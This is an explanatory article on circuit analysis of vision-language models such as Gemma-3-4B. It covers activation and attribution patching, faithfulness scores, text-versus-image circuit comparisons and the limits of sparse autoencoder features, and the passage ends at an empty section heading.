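# Circuit Analysis of Large Multimodal Models and the Risk of Oversimplified Explanations

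## How vision-language models are built and what a circuit is

Circuit analysis explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts that produce it and working out how they interact. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Developers design the training process, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine what the network does, so nobody has a plan of how the trained network works. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal such as controlling it.

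Most of this work has dealt with language models, which take in text. Multimodal models also take in other kinds of data. The kind most studied at circuit level is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. Someone can give it a photograph of a kitchen table, ask how many bananas are on it, and get the answer "three". A circuit explanation of that answer identifies the parts of the model that produced it from the photograph and the question, and describes what each part contributed.

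### From pixels to visual tokens

Gemma-3-4B, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, is a convenient example because anyone can download it, it is small by current standards, and Yang, Xiong and colleagues have already traced circuits in it in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026). *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Gu, Sie and colleagues, 2026) lists its dimensions. The model has 4.3 billion parameters, which are the numbers set during training.

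The software first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels and divides it into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. The model's vision encoder then turns the patches into a sequence of vectors, which are lists of numbers. Gemma's encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network of about 417 million parameters trained on images paired with captions. The encoder combines information across patches, so the vector for a patch of banana skin can also reflect what lies around it.

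Passing on all 4,096 vectors would require much more computation in the rest of the model, so Gemma averages each 4 by 4 block of neighbouring vectors into one, leaving a 16 by 16 grid. A matrix multiplication then converts each averaged vector into a vector of 2,560 numbers, the size the language part uses. These 256 vectors are the visual tokens. Each corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, though it may carry information from elsewhere in the picture.

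Detail can be lost before an image is turned into visual tokens. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) lists unreadable text and vanishing small objects among the effects of the fixed resolution, and offers a cropping procedure as a remedy. If a small banana at the back of the table is lost at this stage, later parts of the model cannot count it, and a circuit diagram that begins at the visual tokens will not explain the wrong count.

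Converting text to vectors takes fewer steps. The software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, and looks up one vector for each. Visual tokens have no such vocabulary. Joseph and Nanda, in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, give the example of a yellow patch on a goldfinch, which might stand for the colour, the wing, the species, or birds or animals in general.

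### Inside the language part

The 256 visual tokens join the text tokens in a single sequence, which enters the decoder, the part of the model that generates the answer. Gemma-3-4B's decoder has 34 layers. At every position in the sequence, a vector of 2,560 numbers, called the residual stream, runs through all of them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every layer so far. The stream only carries information between layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, which is how an early layer can affect a much later one.

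Each layer has two stages. The first consists of attention heads, eight per layer in this model and 272 in all. A head moves information between positions. For position *i* it computes a set of weights *A* over the positions *j* that it may draw on, takes a weighted mixture of what their streams contain, and adds the result to the stream at *i*:

$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The matrix *W_V* determines what information the head takes, and *W_O* determines the form in which the head adds it to the residual stream. A separate calculation produces the attention weights, which determine where the head takes information from.

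The second stage is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It has 10,240 neurons per layer in this model, or about 348,000 over the 34 layers. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) treats a neuron as a pair of vectors. The first vector determines how strongly the neuron activates for a given stream, and the neuron then adds the second vector to the stream, scaled by that activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The entry with the highest logit is the most likely next token.

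In Gemma 3, image tokens can draw on one another in any direction, but everywhere else information flows only forwards through the sequence. Gu and colleagues point out that image tokens therefore cannot take in a question that follows the image. When the photograph comes first, the streams at its 256 positions are identical whether the user then asks about bananas or about the tablecloth. The model has to select the banana-related information later, at the positions of the question or the answer.

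### Features and superposition

Heads and neurons are parts of the architecture, but they need not match the concepts a person would use to describe the computation. Researchers call a direction in the model's activations a feature when they take it to represent one concept or pattern. If one direction represents "yellow" and another represents "curved", a stream that encodes both contains the sum of the two vectors, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present.

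Features do not always correspond to individual neurons. OpenAI's 2021 article *multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP, an image-and-text model, could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. They suspected that the information lay in a direction across many neurons, or in something more complicated. Single neurons that activate for several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic, are also common.

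One explanation for both is superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons, so that the features overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in very small networks. One had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles to each other, and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored additional ones that were not at right angles, so an active feature looked like faint activity in its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference because rare features seldom occur together, and a non-linear step filters out much of the remaining noise.

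These were toy networks with artificial data, and the paper leaves open how far the result applies to real networks. The result is still the main reason many researchers no longer treat neurons as the natural unit of explanation and instead look for features with tools such as sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct activations from a few active features out of a large set.

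### Separate and joint training

Many vision-language models are built from two models that have already been trained. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (Lin, Basu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common method. Developers connect a vision encoder to a large language model through a bridge module, such as a few MLP layers, and train the bridge on a large collection of image-text pairs. Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-7B is partly of this type. According to Nikankin and colleagues, its decoder started from the weights of a text-only model. Its attention heads and neurons had therefore already specialised for text before they processed any images.

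Gemma 3's decoder learned from images and text together during pre-training, so images could have shaped its heads and neurons from the beginning. Its encoder was trained separately and stayed frozen while the decoder learned. In InternVL3-14B, another open model, joint training did change the encoder, according to *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026). It is therefore worth checking the encoder and decoder separately before calling a model "natively multimodal".

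Vision-language model designs keep changing. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most sizes of Gemma 4 have a separate vision encoder of 150 or 550 million parameters, but the "unified" 12-billion-parameter version does not. The two smallest models also have an audio encoder. An explanation worked out on one of these designs may not fit another.

Experiments are still needed to show whether joint training gives a model one set of mechanisms for both images and text, as one might expect. Nikankin and colleagues note that models count objects in a picture less accurately than words in a list, and that a similar gap persists even in models whose decoders learned both modalities from scratch.

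### What a circuit is

A model can be drawn as a graph. The nodes are its components (attention heads and single neurons), and the edges are the routes by which one component's output reaches another. A circuit is a small set of connected components, or in later work features, said to perform a given task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Nikankin and colleagues add that it should be minimal. They also tie each component to a position, so a head that acts at both a visual token and the last word of the question counts as two components.

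Images make such a graph very large. Gemma-3-4B has roughly 348,000 heads and neurons, so 256 visual tokens produce about 89 million component-and-position pairs, not counting the tokens in the question.

To find out which parts of the model matter for counting bananas, researchers use activation patching. Suppose one picture shows three bananas and another shows two, with everything else the same. Researchers run the model on the second picture and store its activations. Then they run it on the first picture, but replace the activation at one chosen place with the stored one. If the answer moves from "three" towards "two", that place carries information about the number.

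Che, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Counting Circuits*, studied how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts black dots, using 100 pairs of images that differed in the number of dots but not in layout. Layer by layer, they replaced the activations of whole groups of tokens with those from the other image and recorded how often the answer switched to the other image's count. Replacing the image tokens had a strong effect up to about layer 15. After that, the effect faded, while the effect of replacing the last token of the prompt grew and peaked at layer 23. The number appears to move from the image positions to the position where the answer begins. Replacing the instruction tokens had almost no effect.

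Patching in the instruction could hardly have changed the count, because the instruction was the same in both runs. Patching shows where the *difference* between two inputs matters, so it misses components that do the same work for both pictures. An experiment that compares three dots with five can find where the model represents the number without finding what makes it count dots.

Nikankin and colleagues ranked the components using attribution patching, a fast gradient-based estimate of the effect of patching each one, and then built circuits from the highest-ranked components. Patching every component separately would have taken one run per component, which is far too many.

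Ablation instead removes a part's contribution to see what the model does without it. The simplest version sets the part's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results. They suggested that later parts of the model may rely on an earlier part's average output, which can be far from zero, so they substituted the average over a set of similar sentences. A third option is to use the part's output from another input, such as the picture with two bananas.

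Ablation can also change the mechanism being studied. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They found backup heads that took over a job only after the heads that normally did it were ablated, so examining the intact model alone would not have revealed them.

### The faithfulness score

To test how much of a behaviour a candidate circuit accounts for, researchers usually keep the circuit, ablate the rest of the model, and measure performance on the task. Faithfulness is the share of the model's original performance that remains.

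The measure of performance is normally a logit difference (LD), the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one, here "three" minus "two". For a single prompt, the formula that Nikankin and colleagues use comes to

$$F = \frac{LD_{\text{circuit}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}{LD_{\text{full}} - LD_{\text{ablated}}}$$

where *full* means the intact model, *ablated* means the model with every component ablated, and *circuit* means the model with everything outside the circuit ablated. They average the result over the prompts in the task.

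Take some invented figures. The intact model prefers "three" to "two" by 4.0. With every component ablated, a preference of 0.5 is left over, perhaps because the model leans slightly towards one number whatever the picture. With only the circuit working, the preference is 3.3. Then

$$F = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.8$$

Subtracting 0.5 from both the numerator and the denominator keeps the score from including a preference that exists without the circuit. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the intact model on this measure, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model. Nikankin and colleagues call a circuit sufficient if it is the smallest they can find that scores above 0.8.

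Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so a difference of 4.0 means that the model gives "three" about 55 times the probability of "two", while 3.3 means about 27 times. A circuit with a faithfulness of 0.8 can therefore give the same answer as the whole model at half the odds. Nobody would notice this on an easy picture, but on a harder one, where the whole model only slightly prefers "three", the missing fifth could change the answer.

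### When a simplification becomes an oversimplification

Every circuit explanation simplifies the model, since a complete list of Gemma's 4.3 billion parameters would be useless to a reader. An explanation is oversimplified when it leaves out something that would change its predictions on the inputs people apply it to. The same diagram can therefore be adequate for one purpose and misleading for another.

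Some simplifications leave parts out. Yang and colleagues delete connections whose estimated contribution falls below a threshold, since a graph with all of them would be unreadable. Wang and colleagues studied only the attention heads in GPT-2 small, not the MLPs. Such omissions are risky because parts that seem dispensable one at a time may be necessary as a group. In Wang and colleagues' own checks, knocking out any single MLP after the first left the model performing well, but knocking out all of them together made it unable to do the task.

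Other simplifications replace part of the model with an approximation. Yang and colleagues replace each MLP in Gemma's decoder with a transcoder, a sparse network trained to imitate what the MLP does to its input. The imitation is imperfect, so they include the difference between the two outputs in their graph as an error node. This is more honest than dropping the difference, because readers can see how much of the computation the transcoder failed to reproduce, but the error node doesn't explain what the missing computation was doing.

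The remaining kind involves naming and grouping. Yang and colleagues ask human experts to merge features with similar functions into one node of the final diagram. A node marked "banana" is easier to follow than a dozen separate features, but it hides any differences between them, for instance if one activates only for ripe fruit. Prompts can also be grouped before anyone draws a diagram. The usual workflow averages each component's importance over all the prompts in a dataset and returns a single circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticises this because no step checks whether the model handles all the prompts the same way.

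Whether these omissions matter depends on the images the explanation is used for. Suppose that a circuit for counting bananas lacks a few heads that matter only when the fruit overlaps. For pictures of single bananas on a table, the explanation predicts the model's answers correctly, and including the extra heads would complicate it unnecessarily. For a photograph of a market stall where bananas overlap, the same explanation is oversimplified, and a high faithfulness score on the table pictures does not reveal this.

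### From single neurons to circuits in larger models

Research on multimodal models began with single neurons. In 2021 OpenAI reported neurons in CLIP that activated for one subject in several forms, including a "Spider-Man" neuron that responded to a picture of a spider, an image of the written word "spider" and the comic-book character. Circuit analysis developed mainly on text models. Also in 2021, Elhage and colleagues set out the mathematics for transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. In 2022 Wang and colleagues published a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence. If the sentence introduces Mary and John and stops as John is handing somebody a drink, the model supplies "Mary". *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) summarises how researchers first did the patching by hand and later automated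 the search. In 2023 and 2024 several groups used causal interventions to find important layers in vision-language models, but in early 2025 Lin and colleagues still called extracting task-specific circuits from multimodal models an open problem. That June, Nikankin and colleagues published circuits of heads and neurons for five visual tasks. In February 2026 Yang and colleagues published what they describe as the first framework for tracing circuits of learned features in a vision-language model.

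The models in these studies are modest in size. Yang and colleagues used one with 4 billion parameters, and Nikankin and colleagues used three with 7 to 12 billion. A ranking of leading models that the Gemma Team printed in March 2025 gives no sizes for closed models, but its largest open model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time. In total parameters, that model is more than fifty times the size of the largest one Nikankin and colleagues examined. Even at 7 billion parameters, Che and colleagues considered it intractable to find a complete circuit from image to answer, so they studied only the attention heads that matter most for counting.

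## Finding the components a visual task depends on

To find a circuit, researchers start with pairs of prompts that set the same kind of task but have different answers, such as "three" and "two". They then look for the components whose activations account for the difference. They usually restrict the prompts in two ways to keep the measurement simple.

The answer has to be one word because a vision-language model produces its answer one token at a time, and the researchers use only the logits at the last position of the prompt. Numbers can take several tokens, since the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied split them into digits. For arithmetic questions, the researchers therefore scored only the first digit and checked that the two answers in each pair began with different digits.

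Each position must also hold the same kind of token in every prompt. Otherwise, averaging a component's importance at the fourth token over a thousand prompts would mix unrelated kinds of token. Nikankin and colleagues therefore fitted their text prompts to templates. "Consider", followed by the name of a person or landmark, always took up five tokens, and they cut descriptions of scenes to twenty tokens. They dropped prompts that did not fit. For a task about the order of coloured objects, this left 472 text prompts for one model and 1,865 for each of the others.

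Images do not fit a template the way text prompts do. Gemma turns every picture into 256 visual tokens, but a banana may fall under the fortieth token in one picture and across a dozen later tokens in the next. Text can also be changed very slightly, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes swapping one word for another so that both prompts are ordinary sentences of the same length. No image patch corresponds to a word. An object usually covers several patches, and the encoder has already mixed information between them, so removing one banana can alter visual tokens that cover only tablecloth.

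### Choosing the contrasting image

The easiest way to create a contrasting input is to add noise. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* to study why models report objects that are not in a picture. They ran five models on each picture, first normally and then with random noise added to every visual token. The noise was three times the standard deviation of the visual tokens, enough to reduce the models to guessing. They then restored one attention or MLP stage at a time to its original output and measured how much of the preference for the correct answer returned.

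This works on any picture, but it removes the bananas, the table and the light at once, and it produces activations that would not occur in ordinary use. An all-black or all-white picture avoids the random values but still removes all the content. Neither method can separate the parts of the model that count bananas from the parts that detect any object.

*What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman et al., 2024) proposed using pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as a puppy and a goat, each lying on grass. In BLIP and LLaVA, two older vision-language models, these pairs identified MLPs in the early and middle layers as important, while noise identified only those in the last layers. In BLIP, edits made by an image generator gave much the same results as the photographs, though the generator sometimes introduced flaws such as extra fingers. The researchers concluded that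 noise is unreliable, partly because earlier work on text had also found the middle layers important. That agreement is indirect evidence, since nobody knows in advance which layers a correct method should find.

Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, give a more direct reason for caution. They studied whether information about an image reaches the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, straight from the visual tokens or through the question's tokens. In one experiment, they ran Qwen3-VL-4B on one photograph but replaced the question tokens' activations with those from another, so that the two routes carried different answers. The model's answer followed the visual tokens in 97% of cases when the task was to name an object, but followed the question's tokens in 91% when the task was to say where one object was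 relative to another.

The researchers then replaced the photograph with noise and kept the question's activations from the original run. The model still named the object correctly 82% of the time, through a route it hardly relies on when the photograph is there. Someone who ran only the noise experiment might conclude that the model normally names objects this way.

Real images pose a different problem because few pairs differ in only one respect. Nikankin and colleagues drew the second prompt at random from the same task, requiring only that its answer differ from the first's. Two pictures with different numbers of bananas will usually also differ in layout and background, and some components may score highly because they respond to those differences.

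A minimal edit to the image avoids this where one is available. Salazar and colleagues mirrored the photograph for questions about left and right. Similarly, Che and colleagues used pairs of dot images that differed in the number of dots but not in their layout. Another option is to keep the image fixed and change the prompt. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) shows the model an object in an altered colour and prompts it to answer from either the picture or prior knowledge. Comparing the two cases targets components that determine which source the model uses.

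### The cost of exact patching

Given a pair of images, researchers could in principle patch every component at every position and measure each effect. For Gemma-3-4B, the image positions alone would require about 89 million runs of the model. If each run took a twentieth of a second, one pair would take about 52 days and a hundred pairs about 14 years.

Patching a whole attention or MLP stage at once takes much less compute than patching neurons individually. Liu and colleagues' models each have between 56 and 96 of these stages, few enough to test one by one. But this method doesn't show which of the thousands of neurons in a stage matter.

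### Attribution patching

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. Let *M* be the logit difference between the two answers, treated as a function of one component's activation *a*, and let *δ* be the change that patching would make to *a*. The true effect is

$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

If *M* were a straight line, the effect would equal its slope multiplied by the size of the change. Attribution patching assumes that this is close enough:

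$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$$

Here ∇ₐ*M* is the gradient, the slope of *M* with respect to each number in *a*. A single backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute how each parameter affects the error, gives the gradients for all 89 million cases. Two ordinary runs, one for each picture, give the values of *δ*. The method therefore needs three passes through the model instead of 89 million.

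The estimate is wrong when *M* is not linear between *a* and *a* + *δ*. For example, the function min(*x*, 1) equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Here *x* could be the strength of a component's "banana" signal, which has no further effect on the output once it passes 1. Suppose that patching takes *x* from 3 to 0. The function falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect has a size of 1. But the slope at *x* = 3 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0, and attribution patching makes the component look irrelevant.

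The integrated-gradients version measures the slope at several points on the way. It relies on the fact that the slopes along a path add up to the total change:

$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \nabla_a M(a + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

In practice, researchers average the slope over a few points. With five points, the example uses *x* = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The slope is 1 at 0.6 and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Ten points would give 0.9.

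Nikankin and colleagues used five steps, but to save time they did not move each component separately. They moved the input vectors *e* of the whole prompt gradually between the two versions, and at each step took the gradient for every component *u*:

$$E(u) = \left| (a'_u - a_u)\, \frac{1}{5} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\partial\, LD}{\partial a_u}\bigg|_{e' + \frac{i}{5}(e - e')} \right|$$

All the activations move together, so a component's score also reflects changes in other components. The steps in between blend two pictures' vectors and need not resemble any real photograph. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a component that favours the wrong answer can rank as high as one that favours the right answer.

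### When the estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, worked out where the error comes from. They write it as

$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \text{remainder}$$

where *H* contains the second derivatives of *M*, which describe how the slope itself changes. One might expect the error to depend on how sharply the patched component's own activation function bends. They found that this local curvature tells researchers almost nothing. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large, with a correlation of only 0.04 between the two. Correcting the estimates with the local value produced errors above 750%, worse than leaving them alone.

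Their own correction adds the term ½*δ*ᵀ*Hδ*, which one extra backward pass can compute without writing out *H* in full. A multi-step version divides the change into smaller parts and corrects each. The table gives the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
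|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, recalling a fact | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, recalling a fact | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The correction worked well for choosing a name in most of the models, but in Pythia-410M a single step overshot and doubled the error. It barely helped for recalling facts. The min(*x*, 1) example shows one way this can happen. At *x* = 3 the second derivative is also 0, so the one-step correction adds nothing.

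Errors of this size can change which components are included in a circuit. In GPT-2, one head ranked 7th under exact patching but 27th under attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. To find such cases without exact patching, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate and flag components whose ratio exceeds 0.3. On Pythia-410M, this caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged estimates were not that far off.

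Zhang, Zheng and Wang (*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, 2026) patch a small sample of components exactly and use the errors in their estimates to correct the estimates for the rest. This can help because many of the errors on a single prompt are in the same direction. In Qwen3-32B, a text model, the correction reduced the average error by 14 to 18% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Using errors from one set of prompts to correct estimates on another was less reliable. It reduced the error in average effects by 75 to 79% for factual recall, but raised it by 52% when Qwen2.5-7B had to choose a name.

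Both studies used text models, so the size of the error at visual tokens is unknown. It may be small for circuits made mostly of neurons. Zhang and Wang found typical errors of 4 to 6% for neurons measured after their activation function, compared with about 35% for neurons measured before it. Nikankin and colleagues measured neurons after the activation function.

### Comparing circuits for pictures and text

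Nikankin and colleagues investigated why models do worse on pictures than on text with the same content. Gemma-3-12B, for example, counted objects correctly in 89.3% of word lists but only 73.4% of pictures. The researchers wrote five tasks, each with a picture version and a text version. The model had to count objects, do a sum, name the colour of the object at a given place in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, or judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. The researchers checked the generated counting pictures by hand and removed photographs that gave the answer away, such as one of a basketball player holding a ball.

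They ranked the components on three-quarters of the prompts and used the rest for testing. Starting with the highest-ranked components, they looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 80%. Faithfulness is an imperfect measure, but using the same threshold for both versions allows a comparison. The table shows circuit size as a percentage of each model's components at all positions, with text first and images second.

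| Model | Arithmetic | Counting | Colour by position | Sentiment | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 1 / 3 | 5 / 8 | 2 / 8 | 2 / 10 | 2 / 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2 / 5 | 5 / 20 | 2 / 7 | 10 / 20 | 5 / 20 |
| Pixtral-12B | 6 / 7 | 7 / 20 | 5 / 20 | 20 / 20 | 5 / 20 |

The reported averages are 7% for text and 15% for images, though the rounded figures in the table average about 5% and 13%. Image circuits are larger partly because images take up more positions. Even a small percentage can be a large number, since 15% of the 89 million cases in Gemma-3-4B would be more than 13 million. The method selects components by score without tracing the connections between them, so it does not show which component passes information to which.

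The researchers measured the overlap between each task's two circuits by dividing the number of components in both by the number in either, then adjusting for the overlap that random circuits of the same sizes would have. The overlap averaged 12% at the question positions, although the question had almost the same wording in both versions, and 38% at the last position, where the answer begins. There was almost no overlap at the positions of the image or the text describing it. The pattern was the same in Gemma, even though its decoder had been trained on images and text together, so joint training does not guarantee shared components.

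These percentages probably make the circuits look somewhat more different than they are. If a text circuit with 7% of the components lay entirely inside an image circuit with 15%, the measured overlap would still be below 50%. Errors in attribution patching could also move components across the cut-off in one version but not the other.

To test whether the different components do different work, the researchers swapped components between the text and image circuits and measured faithfulness again. They did this in both directions, one group of positions at a time. Swapping the components at the question positions or the last position made little difference, but swapping those that process the picture or its text equivalent reduced faithfulness to the level of randomly chosen components. The models therefore seem to handle the question and the answer in much the same way for both versions,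 even though they use different components, which also means that more than one circuit can pass the same test. The main difference is in how the models process the picture or its text equivalent.

The researchers then found that the visual tokens become more like the tokens of the equivalent text from layer to layer, but much of this change comes after the model has passed their information on to later positions. To make the text-like versions available sooner, they ran the model once, copied the visual tokens' activations from a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This technique, called back-patching, raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. It also raised accuracy by 3.2 to 4.6 points on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs.

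Back-patching gives the model extra computation as well as better-aligned tokens, so the researchers ran a control in which they back-patched the text prompts. The gains were smaller in roughly 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but Qwen2-VL-7B already answered 99.2% of the text arithmetic questions correctly and had almost no room to improve, whereas it started at 67.6% on the pictures. The 4.6-point gain is also an average of the best results from a search over many combinations of layers, so it may overstate the gain on new prompts.

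### Whether multimodal models have circuits at all

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that multimodal models have no analogue of circuits, because influence between modalities often travels through distributed pathways that researchers cannot separate into modules. The results above contradict this under the definition of a circuit that circuit researchers use. Nikankin and colleagues found subsets of components that preserve more than 80% of performance on all five visual tasks in all three models. When Liu and colleagues weakened the components they had linked to reporting absent objects, these errors fell by up to 76%, while accuracy dropped by at most 2 percentage points. They ran this test on ordinary pictures, so the main objection to the noise they used to find the components does not apply to it.

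Agarwal's point about distributed pathways is better supported. Liu and colleagues found 26 to 48 relevant attention and MLP stages per model, or between a third and three-quarters of all stages. Restoring a group of these stages together had, on average, only 32% of the sum of their separate effects, because they carry overlapping information. Image circuits also take up as much as 20% of a model. These results look very different from the 26 attention heads that Wang and colleagues described in GPT-2 small.

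He also argues that researchers have no shared units to compare across different types of encoder. This is not a problem inside the decoder, where the same heads and neurons process visual and text tokens. The objection still applies to explanations that run from the pixels to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues' circuits don't cover that whole path, because they start at the visual tokens.

Finally, he argues that modalities become so entangled that changing one activation has unpredictable effects. Salazar and colleagues' experiments with paired photographs show that patching can give clear and consistent results, but their other experiments partly support him. When they blocked the last token from drawing on the image, accuracy at naming objects did not fall, because the model could still get the information through the question.

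### What simple tasks leave unknown

Nikankin and colleagues kept to single images and simple questions because open models in 2025 struggled with harder visual reasoning, and a circuit for a task a model cannot do means little. They chose scenes with four objects because five made the models much less accurate. They suggest that results might differ for tasks such as navigating a visual environment, where pictures should be more useful than text. The tasks they studied have one-word answers, so they also leave out descriptions and multi-step reasoning, in which the model has to keep using the image as it writes.

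There is evidence that simple images can be misleading. Salazar and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B where a single object was in a picture. For coloured shapes on a plain grid, the answer came straight from the visual tokens in every case, but for photographs it came through the question's tokens in 90% of cases. The model also relied more on the question's tokens to name an object when the prompt listed the permitted answers, although its accuracy hardly changed. The researchers patched whole groups of tokens, so it is not yet clear which heads and neurons change when the route changes.

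## Choosing between neurons and learned features

Nikankin and colleagues built their circuits from attention heads and neurons, which every transformer has. Other researchers use features that a second network learns to extract from the model's activations. The choice matters because a circuit diagram can misrepresent the model even when all its connections are correct.

This can happen when a unit mixes concepts. In a well-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Suppose a diagram shows this neuron feeding into the answer "cat" and labels it "cat face". The connection exists, but anyone relying on the label would wrongly expect the neuron to stay inactive on a picture of a car park.

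A unit can also represent only part of a concept. If one unit activates for photographs of bananas and another for the word "banana", a reader may conclude that the model handles the two separately, even if both units feed the same later computation. Someone who ablates the photograph unit to remove the concept will leave the word unit working.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Sparse autoencoders rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that every activation is a sum of a few feature directions. The autoencoder tries to recover both the directions and their strengths from the activations alone. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

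$$z = \Pi\big(W_{enc}(x - b_0) + b\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, z + b_0$$

Here *x* is the activation and *z* is the list of feature strengths. The list is much longer than *x*, but the function Π sets most of its entries to zero. Each column of *W_dec* is the direction of one feature, so the second equation rebuilds the activation by adding up the active features' directions. The vectors *b* and *b₀* are fixed offsets that the autoencoder also learns.

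An autoencoder eight times as wide as the residual stream of Gemma-3-4B would have 20,480 features. With that many to choose from, it could reconstruct almost anything if it could use them all at once, so training has to limit how many are active. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, describe the two usual ways of doing this. The older one adds a penalty on the total of the feature strengths:

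$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty also makes the strengths too low, because shrinking them always reduces it. The newer method, Top-K, drops the penalty and keeps only the *K* largest strengths for each input. It also adds a term that encourages unused features to activate, since some otherwise never do.

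Training rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations and for using few features to do so. Neither objective refers to meaning. Researchers hope that the features that best meet both objectives are also the concepts the model uses, but these features can differ from the model's concepts in several known ways.

### Splitting, absorption and random seeds

Feature splitting occurs when a wider autoencoder replaces one general feature with several narrow ones. An autoencoder with a few thousand features might have a single feature for bananas, while a larger autoencoder trained on the same activations might have separate features for bunches, peeled bananas and bananas in cartoons. Both can reconstruct the activations well. The number of nodes in a circuit therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's width, which the researcher chose before looking at the model.

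Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "fruit" and "banana" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 whenever a banana is present. An autoencoder that keeps them separate incurs a penalty of 2λ for every banana. It could instead store a single "banana" feature that points halfway between the two. Activating this feature with strength √2 gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of 1.41λ, so training favours it. The "fruit" feature then activates for apples and pears but not for bananas.

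In a circuit for answering "Is there any fruit on the table?", the "fruit" node would be active for a bowl of apples and inactive for a bunch of bananas. A reader might conclude that the model uses a different mechanism for bananas. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues described real cases in language models, where features that seemed to detect words starting with a particular letter failed on some of those words because a feature for the specific word had taken over that role.

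The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random starting values used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, a text model, and changed only the random seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% of them appeared under different seeds. Top-K autoencoders varied more than those trained with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a set of learned features is a useful way to divide up the activations but should not be read as a complete list of what the model uses.

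A circuit made of such features may still predict the model's behaviour correctly. But if a second team retrains the autoencoder and finds no node matching an important one in the first team's diagram, that alone doesn't show that either team made a mistake.

### One concept, two directions

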